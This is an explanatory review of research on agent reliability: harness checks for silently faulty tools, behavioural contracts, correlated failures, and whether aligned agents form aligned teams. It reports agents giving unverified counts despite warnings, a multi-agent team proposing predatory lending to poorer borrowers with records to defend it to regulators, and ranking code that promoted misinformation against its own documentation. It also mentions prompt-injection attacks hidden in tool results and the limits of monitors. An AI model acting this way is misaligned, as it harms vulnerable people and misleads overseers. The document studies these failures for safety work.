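Dip and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers to measure how agents respond to wrong but well-formed inputs. The agent had to count how many of 400 invented records met two or three conditions, such as being a tumour sample and having passed quality control. It queried a catalogue that returned only a number, so it could not inspect the records. The researchers made the catalogue fail in six ways, such as ignoring a condition, treating "and" as "or", or never reporting more than five. The fault recurred on every call, so asking again gave the same wrong number.

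Seven open-weight models, from Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) to Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion), attempted 36 tasks twice under each fault and twice with no fault. The table gives averages over the seven models. "Extra queries" are related questions that the harness sends to the same service to check whether its answers are consistent.

| Protection | Wrong answers with a fault | Right answers without a fault |
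|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Checklist for inspecting each result | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Second model reviews each call before it runs | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| Model as judge, sees only the response | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Model as judge, also sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Warning based on the extra queries | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
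| The same warning and permission together | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Judge sees the extra queries, harness blocks what it flags | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness withholds any count that fails the extra queries | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A judge that saw only the response had no evidence of an error, because a wrong count looks like a right one. When the harness blocked everything this judge flagged, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. But in 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent still reported the suspect number.

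The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in sound runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned it. Many gave a number because the question asked for one. When there was a warning, allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference, but the effect varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from none with one model to 59% with another.

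Only enforcement by the harness worked with every model. The harness, which Dip and colleagues call SilentGuard, removes a count that fails the check twice and notifies the agent that the number could not be verified. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself returns "cannot be determined". With this enforcement, no model gave a wrong answer in more than 4% of faulty runs.

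Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave similar results. Without protection, Sol was wrong in 89.4% of faulty runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. A warning reduced Sol's error rate to 11.3%, but Terra's was still 53.9% and Luna's 63.2%. A team that found a warning effective with one model could therefore lose that protection by switching to another. With SilentGuard, all three were wrong in at most 1.4% of faulty runs. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may respond better to warnings.

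SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by declining to answer. In faulty runs, 95.8% of its responses were "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of its tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

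Agents did recover when they learned what was wrong with a request. In a test with nine of the real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard compared each filter name with the service's published list and returned an error if the name was not on it, so the agent could rewrite the query. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% without protection to 21.3% with SilentGuard, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The filter-name check alone did just as well as the full system.

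### Proving a count wrong without knowing the right one

The extra queries test invariants, which are relationships that hold between all correct answers. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples and 90 samples that passed quality control, with 30 samples in both groups. The number of samples in both groups cannot exceed the size of either group. If the service treats "and" as "or", it returns 180, which the harness can reject because it is more than 120.

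This rule misses the most common fault in the real services. If the service ignores condition B, it returns 120 for "A and B", 120 for A, and 400 for B. The first number is no larger than either of the others. Dip and colleagues therefore use a stricter invariant. Every tumour sample either passed quality control or did not, so the two groups must add up:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

| Behaviour of the service | A and B | A and not B | A | "Cannot exceed" rule | Sum |
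|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 90 | 120 | Passes | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | Passes | Fails |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 180 | 340 | 120 | Fails | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | Passes | Fails |
| Also counts near matches for B | 45 | 75 | 120 | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows the limit of the method. A service that applies the wrong definition consistently satisfies the equation, just as the reversed ticket scale satisfied the schema. The check caught 2.8% of the wrong answers from a service built to be consistently wrong. Another test, run without agents, used six new kinds of fault that the check was not designed for. The share of counts that were wrong fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

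The equation can also fail when the service is correct. If 10 tumour samples have no recorded quality status, they may match neither "B" nor "not B", so the two groups add up to 110, which is 10 short of the total. Live data changing between queries can also break it. The check requires two extra queries per condition but no extra model calls.

Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. On the original six faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. But on the new faults, the harness marked 49 repaired counts as verified even though they were wrong.

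### Rules learned from clean responses

For many tools, nobody can write an exact equation. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program to derive rules from responses recorded while the tools worked properly. If a price appeared in at least three responses and was always positive, the program concluded that prices must be positive. Other rules required certain fields, or required the flight number in a reply to match the one in the request. The rules act as a contract for the tool's output, although the tool's owner has not agreed to them.

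Such rules cause false alarms when the recorded responses don't cover every allowed value. If every recorded price was in dollars, euros or pounds, a genuine price in yen breaks the rule. In an audit, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of sound ones. At a rate of 1.39%, an agent that reads ten sound results has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

SilentGuard therefore treats learned rules more cautiously than exact ones. It estimates a rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples in which the rule held. It withholds a result that breaks the rule only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean examples. No learned rule in the tests had more than 52, so when a result broke one, the harness warned the agent but did not withhold the result.

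Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor never withholds a result. It adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to redo the step, and leaves the decision to the agent. They tested it on ToolMaze, a set of multi-step tasks in which some tools return flawed data. Across four models, the monitor raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a simulated shop, one model completed 55 of 100 runs with the monitor and 41 without it.

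Dip and colleagues tested the same monitor on their counting tasks and found 72.2% of answers wrong, which seems to conflict with these gains. Most of the difference comes from the kinds of fault tested. A negative price breaks a learned rule, but a wrong count is still a positive whole number, and the learned rules raised an alarm in only 3.5% of faulty counting runs. ToolMaze also usually offers another tool for the same step, and half of its silent faults affect only the first call, whereas the fault in the counting tasks never went away.

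The studies also measured different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, while Dip and colleagues counted wrong answers. A harness that turns every wrong answer into "cannot be determined" scores very well on the second measure but gains little on the first. When Dip and colleagues ran the monitor on ToolMaze, agents completed 30.5% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 23.2% using a checklist. The monitor can therefore help on ToolMaze and still fail on counts.

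Both studies found that a warning alone helps little. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternative tools from the notice, agents did no better than with no notice, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. In the counting tasks, 37.2% of answers were wrong when the warning also named recovery tools, compared with 70.1% when it did not. A warning seems to help mainly when it gives the agent another option, whether a different tool or permission not to answer.

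The monitor has clear limits. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without it, because most of the faults did not stop them from finishing. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested it on faults modelled on Wei Wu's incidents and written by someone who had not seen its rules. It detected about 46% of these faults and did not increase task completion. With one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text, which is most of what agents send each other.

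### How a partial result becomes a stronger claim

A result can also mislead when every item in it is correct. In their audit of ToolUniverse, Singh and colleagues describe what they call silent amplification, in which a fairly harmless limitation of one component turns into a false claim further along. One of their examples is EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 molecular structures, where a search returns at most 1,000 rows. Suppose that 4,000 entries match a search:

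1. The search returns the first 1,000 entries and reports success.
2. The wrapper passes them to the agent without mentioning that there are more.
3. The agent reports that 1,000 structures match, as if the list were complete.
4. A second agent looks for a particular structure in the list, does not find it and reports that nobody has published it.

The fourth step contains a false claim, though the first does not. Singh and colleagues tested single agents, so the fourth step is an extrapolation from their results. If the service also returned the total number of matches, a harness could stop the process early, because 1,000 entries out of 4,000 would show that the list was incomplete.

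Missing metadata has a similar effect. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, files results for phospho-SMAD3, a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3, under the name SMAD3. An agent could attribute a finding about the modified form to the protein in general. The same database gives each binding site a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely the site is to be a false discovery. A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent took it for a raw count. The ClinicalTrials.gov wrapper returned an empty list of outcomes without the website's notice "No Results Posted". A reader could easily conclude that a trial had found no effect, when its results had not been posted.

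The audit shows how amplification can happen but does not measure how often it does. A language model proposed the test cases by searching the documentation for likely faults, so the sample favours tools and features that already seemed likely to have them.

### What carries over to handoffs between agents

In the experiments described so far, agents receive their inputs from tools rather than from other agents, but some of the lessons probably carry over. If agents report numbers despite an explicit warning that they may be wrong, a note such as "low confidence" in a handoff is unlikely to stop the next agent from using a doubtful value. It would be safer for the harness to withhold the value and for the contract to allow "cannot be determined" as an output. The next component then needs a rule for that case. In the ticket queue, the router could send any ticket without a verified priority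 to a person.

An agent's output is harder to check than a count because free text has few exact invariants. *Maat* (2026), a system that checks handoffs between agents against contracts, can reject only defects that break a rule somebody has encoded. Approximate invariants may still be useful. For example, the harness could send the triage agent a ticket twice, the second time with the sentence "No customer can pay" added. The addition should never make the ticket less urgent, so the priority number should not rise. After the scale is reversed, an ordinary ticket would go from 3 to 5 and fail the check. Nobody would need to decide the ticket's correct priority in advance. Since an agent's answers vary, the harness would need several such failures before raising an alarm.

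Early checks are probably more useful than late ones. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), which studies errors in sequences of agents, found that the timing of a check mattered more than the tool used. Once an agent has used an invented figure to derive a new claim, the error is harder to detect.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents working in teams on 100 tasks, including web navigation and programming. In the basic chain, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and a final agent made the decision. Among failed runs with complete records, 76.2% were silent when part of a message was missing, compared with 26.3% when the content was corrupted. When the worker's evidence never arrived, no failure was silent.

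In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required fields. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. The study's silent failures therefore include some correct but unsupported answers.

Sending evidence to the final agent by a second route helped far more than changing the model. When the worker also sent its evidence directly to the final agent, the team succeeded in 53.0% of damaged runs, compared with 3.3% for the basic chain. On a matched set of runs, adding this route rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) similarly explains that later stages recover if they can re-derive the lost information.

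But Zhou and colleagues damaged only one of the two copies, after the worker had produced its evidence correctly. They found that recovery failed when the same fault reached every route. If an update makes the worker produce wrong evidence, both copies contain the same error, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

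## Behavioural contracts for agents and the test of their independence assumption

Two agents that run on the same model may fail on the same tasks, in which case one is a poor check on the other. This matters for contracts that state how often an agent must meet its obligations, because developers want to use these figures to calculate how reliable a whole chain is.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extended Meyer's design by contract from a single call to an agent's whole session. The table lists the parts of such a contract, with invented examples for the triage agent.

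| Part | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Must hold before the agent starts | The ticket contains text |
| Hard invariants | Must hold at every step | The priority is a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Soft invariants | May fail briefly if the agent recovers | The explanation has at most 50 words |
| Hard governance rules | Every action must obey them | The agent never closes a ticket itself |
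| Soft governance rules | Actions may break them briefly | A ticket takes at most 2,000 tokens |
| Recovery | Corrects a broken soft rule | Ask the model for a shorter explanation |

A program checks the rules at each step t. C_hard(t) is the share of hard rules that hold at that step, and C_soft(t) is the share of soft rules. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if, once the preconditions hold,

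P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ by step min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

The agent must keep all hard rules throughout the session with probability at least p. With the same probability, whenever it breaks more than a share δ of the soft rules, it must recover within k steps and before the session ends.

Suppose the triage agent has ten soft rules, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, and hands its result to the router at the end of the session. Under the contract, the router receives a whole number from 1 to 5 at least 95% of the time. The draft explanation may break one soft rule, but if it breaks two, the agent has two steps to repair at least one of them.

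Recovery makes long sessions much more manageable. An agent that keeps its soft rules 99% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of keeping them for 100 steps in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance that it leaves none unrepaired over those 100 steps is at least 95% (1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05). Recovery doesn't help with hard rules, because a single violation breaks the contract.

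The meanings of the three symbols have changed between papers. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj) uses δ for a limit on a separate drift score and k for a number of consecutive observations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − δ as a confidence level. A contract with δ = 0.1 is valid under all three definitions but guarantees something different under each.

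### The drift score

Compliance figures reveal a problem only after the agent has broken a rule. The drift score is meant to give an earlier warning:

D(t) = w_c × (1 − C(t)) + w_d × JSD(recent actions, reference actions)

C(t) is the weighted share of all rules that the agent is following. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the mix of the agent's recent actions with the mix from a period when it behaved correctly. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The weights w_c and w_d default to 0.6 and 0.4.

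If the triage agent's labels count as its actions, the reversed scale leaves the drift score at zero, because the agent still follows every rule in the table and the mix of labels stays the same. When a withdrawn model causes an error handler to give every ticket a 3, the divergence is 0.17, so the score rises to only 0.07. An alarm set at 0.1 would not go off, even though no model is reading the tickets.

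Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. The software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The follow-up paper concedes that this comparison mainly shows the value of having a detector, because an agent without a contract cannot report a violation.

### Multiplying reliabilities

For a chain in which agent A passes work to agent B, Bhardwaj sets four conditions:

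- A's output has a type that B accepts.
- A's postcondition, together with a rule for the handoff, implies B's precondition.
- B's governance rules forbid nothing that A's allow.
- After A has recovered from a violation, its output is still acceptable to B.

A recovery step that shortens an explanation by deleting the product's name would break the last condition if B needs that name.

If the conditions hold and both agents always satisfy their contracts, the chain satisfies the combined contract. If agents satisfy their contracts only most of the time, Bhardwaj multiplies the success probabilities of the agents and handoffs. With five agents that each succeed 95% of the time and four handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, the chain should succeed at least 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ = 71.4% of the time.

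This step requires a fifth condition, conditional independence:

P(B succeeds | A succeeds and the handoff is sound) = P(B succeeds | the handoff is sound)

Once B has received a sound handoff, knowing whether A kept its contract must not help predict whether B will keep its own. Bhardwaj considered this condition met if the agents ran on separate instances of a model or came from different providers. He also warned that the product could be too optimistic if they shared a model.

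### Failures on the same tasks

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) reports a test of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had kept every hard rule. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, while the second ran on three different models, with 6,000 missions for each.

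| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Neither failed | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one did. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing after the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing after the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were unrelated.

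Two instances of Mistral Small failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

Using a different model reduced the association, but choosing it from a different vendor brought no further reduction. The overlap was higher with Gemma than with Ministral because Ministral failed more often on its own, which lowers the overlap even if its other failures coincide with the first agent's. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences, and the gap between 131 and 107 could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that a different vendor would help, and reported that this prediction failed. With only one model in each category, the test can't show whether mixing vendors helps in general.

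In a handoff, a bad output from the first agent can also make the second fail, which would raise the overlap even if the models had different weaknesses. But in smaller tests where the agents never saw each other's work, two instances of one model again failed together more often than two different models did. The overlap for one same-model pair was 82.5%.

Difficult tasks probably explain another part of the association, since even agents from different vendors had an odds ratio above 100. The low temperature of 0.2 may also have made two instances of the same model more alike.

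The main test used only mid-sized models. A smaller test, with 1,901 usable missions, used the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. The overlap was only 29%, mainly because Grok rarely failed. Mistral Small failed on 5.9% of these missions, compared with 37.2% when it followed another instance of itself, so upgrading the first agent apparently helped the unchanged second agent.

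### A reviewer and a chain

Suppose a writer agent makes a mistake in 10% of documents, and a reviewer agent would overlook a mistake in 10% of documents. If these failures are independent, a faulty document gets past the reviewer 1% of the time. With an overlap of 90%, the probability x that both fail follows from

x / (0.1 + 0.1 − x) = 0.9

which gives x = 9.5%. Of 1,000 documents, 100 contain a mistake, and the reviewer misses about 95 of them instead of 10.

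The overlap may be lower for agents that fail less often than those in the test. If the odds ratio for these agents is still 784, x is about 9% and the conclusion barely changes. The reviewer would be more useful if the association were much weaker.

The same dependence helps when every step in a chain must succeed:

| Outcome for two agents that each fail 10% of the time | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
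|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 9.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 1% |
| Both succeed | 81% | 89.5% |

If agents tend to fail on the same missions, fewer missions are lost than if their failures were independent, so multiplying their success rates underestimates how often they all succeed. In the test with two instances of Mistral Small, the product was 38.1%, but both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions. Bhardwaj had warned that the product would be too high, which happens only if the agents tend to fail on different tasks.

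Agents that share a model may also change together when the provider updates it. If the new version starts giving a 3 to tickets that used to get a 2, a reviewer running on the same version will probably accept the new score. A reviewer on another model is more likely to flag it, though the test suggests the two models would still share many failures.

### Bounds without independence

A team can avoid the independence assumption by calculating the worst case. If m agents succeed with probabilities p₁ to p_m, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

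max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1))

In the worst case, the agents' failures never coincide. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could each fail on a different quarter of the missions, so that no mission succeeds. The bound is zero whenever the average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 90% for ten agents. The bound is more useful for very reliable agents. For the five agents and four handoffs above, it is 67%, not far below the 71.4% from multiplication.

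Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact success rate of the chain if each rate is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. Bensalem and colleagues use this rule for three layers of safety checks around a single agent. In the test with two instances of Mistral Small, the first succeeded on 60.6% of missions, and the second succeeded on 98.6% of the missions where the first had succeeded. The product is the observed joint success rate of 59.7%. But a team can measure the second agent's conditional rate only by running the two agents together.

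Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate for teams that have tested parts of a system together but not the whole. Four agents have 16 combinations of success and failure. A linear program finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, across all probability distributions over these combinations that fit the measured success rates.

For example, suppose three agents each succeed on 80 of 100 missions. These rates guarantee only that all three succeed together on at least 40. If each pair succeeds together on 70 missions, that minimum rises to 60.

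The researchers calculated the certificate for four instances of one model on 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, it guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.55%, after allowing for sampling error. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.16%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of missions. Because the researchers had run all four together, they could also have calculated an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 50% directly from that figure. The certificate is more useful when no such figure exists, but only for short chains, because each additional agent doubles the number of combinations.

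Filling the gap with a statistical model of how failures coincide is riskier. In one simulation, the model was wrong in a way that data on single agents and pairs could not reveal. Its 95% lower bound should have been below the true success rate in 95% of trials, but it was below it in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000. The bound did worse with more data because the estimate became more precise around the wrong value.

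### After a component changes

All these figures describe the components that produced the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit a certificate to the tested mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents, and state that a model upgrade invalidates it. Bensalem and colleagues say that a contract's structure can carry over to a new model, but that its probabilities must be measured again.

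A newer model may comply with its contracts less often than the model it replaces. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents use data from tools while it is still valid and pass it on unaltered. Successive versions of GPT complied in 23%, 71%, 49% and 75% of runs. A team that measured the second version and then upgraded to the third without retesting would have overestimated compliance by 22 percentage points.

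Continuous monitoring doesn't automatically solve this. Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a certificate based on sequential testing that a team can stop after any mission. If the system does not meet the target, the risk of ever issuing the certificate is at most 5%. Once issued, the certificate remains in force, and in one demonstration it did so through 340 failures in a row. It is correct as a record of past evidence, but an operator who mistook it for the current status would not notice that an update had broken the agent.

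### Rules that can outlast a model

A rule that a program checks before every action does not depend on an earlier model's success rate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which applies such rules, called contracts, to an agent's tool calls. Each contract consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorizations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorized limit.

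ContrAgent turns each contract into a small program that tracks the sequence of calls. It can require approval before any refund and block a $50 refund if the limit is $42. It also reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or its surroundings broke the contract's assumption. Other agents count as part of the surroundings, so if a router's contract assumed priorities from 1 to 5, receiving a priority of 7 would count as a fault outside the router.

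The researchers tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service procedures from seven domains, with 40 tasks in each.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When the model was changed to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompt blocked fell to 45%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98% with the same contracts. These rules do not make a weaker model perform its tasks well.

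The contracts carry over only if the tools stay the same. If the tool `refund` were renamed `issue_credit`, a rule that names only `refund` would no longer apply, and the agent could issue credits without approval. If the approval tool were renamed instead, the rule would block every refund, and somebody would soon notice.

### Comparing versions before a switch

Contracts can also miss a change because they judge one version at a time. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, proposed in April that a system should compare each new version with the one in use. Their case is a robot whose skills are separate software modules, and the system makes four checks before replacing one:

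| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the system still call the module? |
| Policy | Do the existing rules still cover everything it may do? |
| Behaviour | Does it act differently in ways that could be unsafe? |
| Recovery | Can the system still stop it or return to the old version? |

The new version runs in a sandbox first, then in shadow mode, where it receives the same inputs as the old version but doesn't control the robot. If it passes, it takes over under monitoring, and the system can still switch back to the old one.

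Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds. Immediate replacement gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4% and there were no unsafe activations. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox alone missed. When behaviour worsened after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

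For the ticket queue, a shadow run would show that 300 of 1,000 tickets had received a different label. This would reveal the reversed scale without anyone deciding the correct labels in advance. But an improved triage agent would also change some labels, so somebody would have to review the differences.

The method requires an announced upgrade and access to both versions, which users of a rented model don't always have. Rollback restores only the component, so urgent tickets that the router has already closed stay closed.

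### Who writes the contract, and what it leaves out

The people who write a contract often also write its test. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote both the contracts and the scoring code for their missions, which may have inflated the measured success rates. This is less likely to explain the differences between models, because the contracts and scoring were the same throughout.

ContrAgent uses a language model to draft rules from a policy document and translates each rule back into plain language for a person to review. This review helps catch wrong translations but not requirements that nobody wrote down.

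A contract can also contain a clause the agent has never seen. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), which checks agents' test environments against contracts, divides clauses into three kinds: those from text the agent can read, such as a tool's description, those from a maintainer's comment in the code, and those the auditors supplied themselves. Its headline results count only the clauses the agent can see. If "1 is the most urgent" appeared only in a code comment, a triage agent that used the opposite scale would break a rule it had no way of knowing.

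*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) lets a contract accept several outcomes, including declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Limits that change often can go into a separate document with its own version number. A team could then lower a refund limit without revising the contract, but an agent that checked only the contract's version would miss the change.

Many requirements can't be checked this way. For τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, Xiao and colleagues encoded 37 rules that a program could check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out rules that depended on facts in the database. In another benchmark, the attacks were instructions hidden in tool results. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these affected only the agent's written reply.

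Applying the rules for combining contracts also requires human judgement. AgentAssert, the software that accompanies Bhardwaj's contracts, calculates the product for a chain but does not check the conditions it depends on. The user has to establish that one agent's output meets the next agent's precondition.

Even the checking software can fail silently when its components store data in different formats. In an earlier version of AgentAssert, one component stored a value under the name `output.pii_detected`, while another stored it as a nested object. A rule that used the first form worked when the software enforced the contract, but always evaluated to false when it measured compliance. The same contract therefore produced two different compliance rates, with no error message. AgentAssert now converts all values to one format and no longer counts a contract it cannot evaluate as either a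 success or a failure.

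## Testing whether aligned agents form an aligned system

A behavioural contract contains rules for a particular task. Model developers also train their models to follow general specifications, which they publish and which describe how a model should behave in any task. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is an example. In a narrow sense, a model is aligned if it follows its developer's specification, whether or not the specification is good.

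A company can conclude that a chain of aligned agents is itself aligned only if alignment is a compositional property, which means that a system has it whenever each of its parts has it. Writing only in English is compositional, because a chain writes only English if every agent in it does. The better depth estimator that made car detection worse showed that accuracy is not compositional. If alignment is not compositional either, a new version of an agent can pass its own alignment test and still make the whole system less aligned.

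### Two capabilities that are harmful only together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that safety is not compositional when safety means being unable to reach a forbidden result. The counterexample needs two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden result f, and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

An agent with only capability u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can reach it together. For example, if one agent can read patients' medical records but cannot send anything outside the hospital, and another can email anyone but cannot open the records, they can leak a record only by combining what they can do.

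The proof takes only a few lines, and Spera acknowledges that the idea is old. Security researchers have long studied attackers who combine individually harmless permissions. The theorem shows that checking agents separately, however carefully, can never guarantee that a combination is safe. It does not show how often combinations are unsafe. It also concerns only what agents are able to do, and an aligned agent that is able to hand over the medical record might still refuse. Only experiments can show whether trained models behave that way.

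Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such steps make the failure possible but aren't necessarily dangerous. For example, booking a flight may require both a price and a visa check.

The theorem does suggest a simple precaution. A company can list the smallest combinations of capabilities that would be dangerous and check whether its agents' joint permissions contain any of them. Spera claims that even deciding whether a given combination belongs on the list is computationally hard, but this appears to be a mistake. The paper's own fast algorithm can decide this with one run on the whole combination and one more for each capability, with that capability left out. Finding every combination that belongs on the list is hard, because their number can grow exponentially.

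Similarly, Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that writes and runs programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. One of their examples is an agent that runs another program first and starts the dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting the danger would require knowing whether the first program finishes, which no general method can determine. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long. These results rule out a universal guarantee, but a company can still test the particular system it uses.

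### One agent against a team of the same model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether aligned agents form an aligned system. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one.

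The researchers modelled each of the ten consulting-firm tasks on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them, so role-playing alone was less likely to explain any difference between it and the team.

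Seven language models from different providers graded the proposals. They based the business score on the criteria of a consulting competition and the ethics score on eight questions adapted from Claude's constitution, such as whether the proposal was free from discrimination.

The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's changes. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The business score was the number of views, and the ethics score depended on the share of misinformation. False articles attracted more views on average, so the two scores conflicted. The other task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the scores measured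 cost and missed cases. The researchers could calculate the scores for both tasks by running the programs, without a judge.

On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the bank example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team recommended looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records that would help defend the practice to regulators, scoring 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

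Refusals could have distorted this comparison because they receive high ethics scores and single agents refused more often. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the difference fell to 2.27 points, so refusals accounted for about 22% of the original difference.

The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a team or a single agent had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a smaller gap than between the language models' ratings of 0.85 and 0.42, but still a large one. The raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is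 unknown how well two raters would have agreed.

### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why teams behaved differently. They found that constraints often disappeared when a manager divided a task. For example, an agent assigned to produce financial projections did so without considering who might be harmed. A single agent, by contrast, saw the whole request.

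One run of the news task shows how far the parts of a system can drift apart. One agent wrote documentation stating that the program should minimize the spread of misinformation. Another wrote the code that ranks the articles, using this formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

With a confidence of 0.8, an article that is probably false (misinformation score 0.9) gets a priority of 0.87, and one that is probably true (misinformation score 0.1) gets 0.31. The program therefore recommended the false article first. Of its 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The program's recommendations also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

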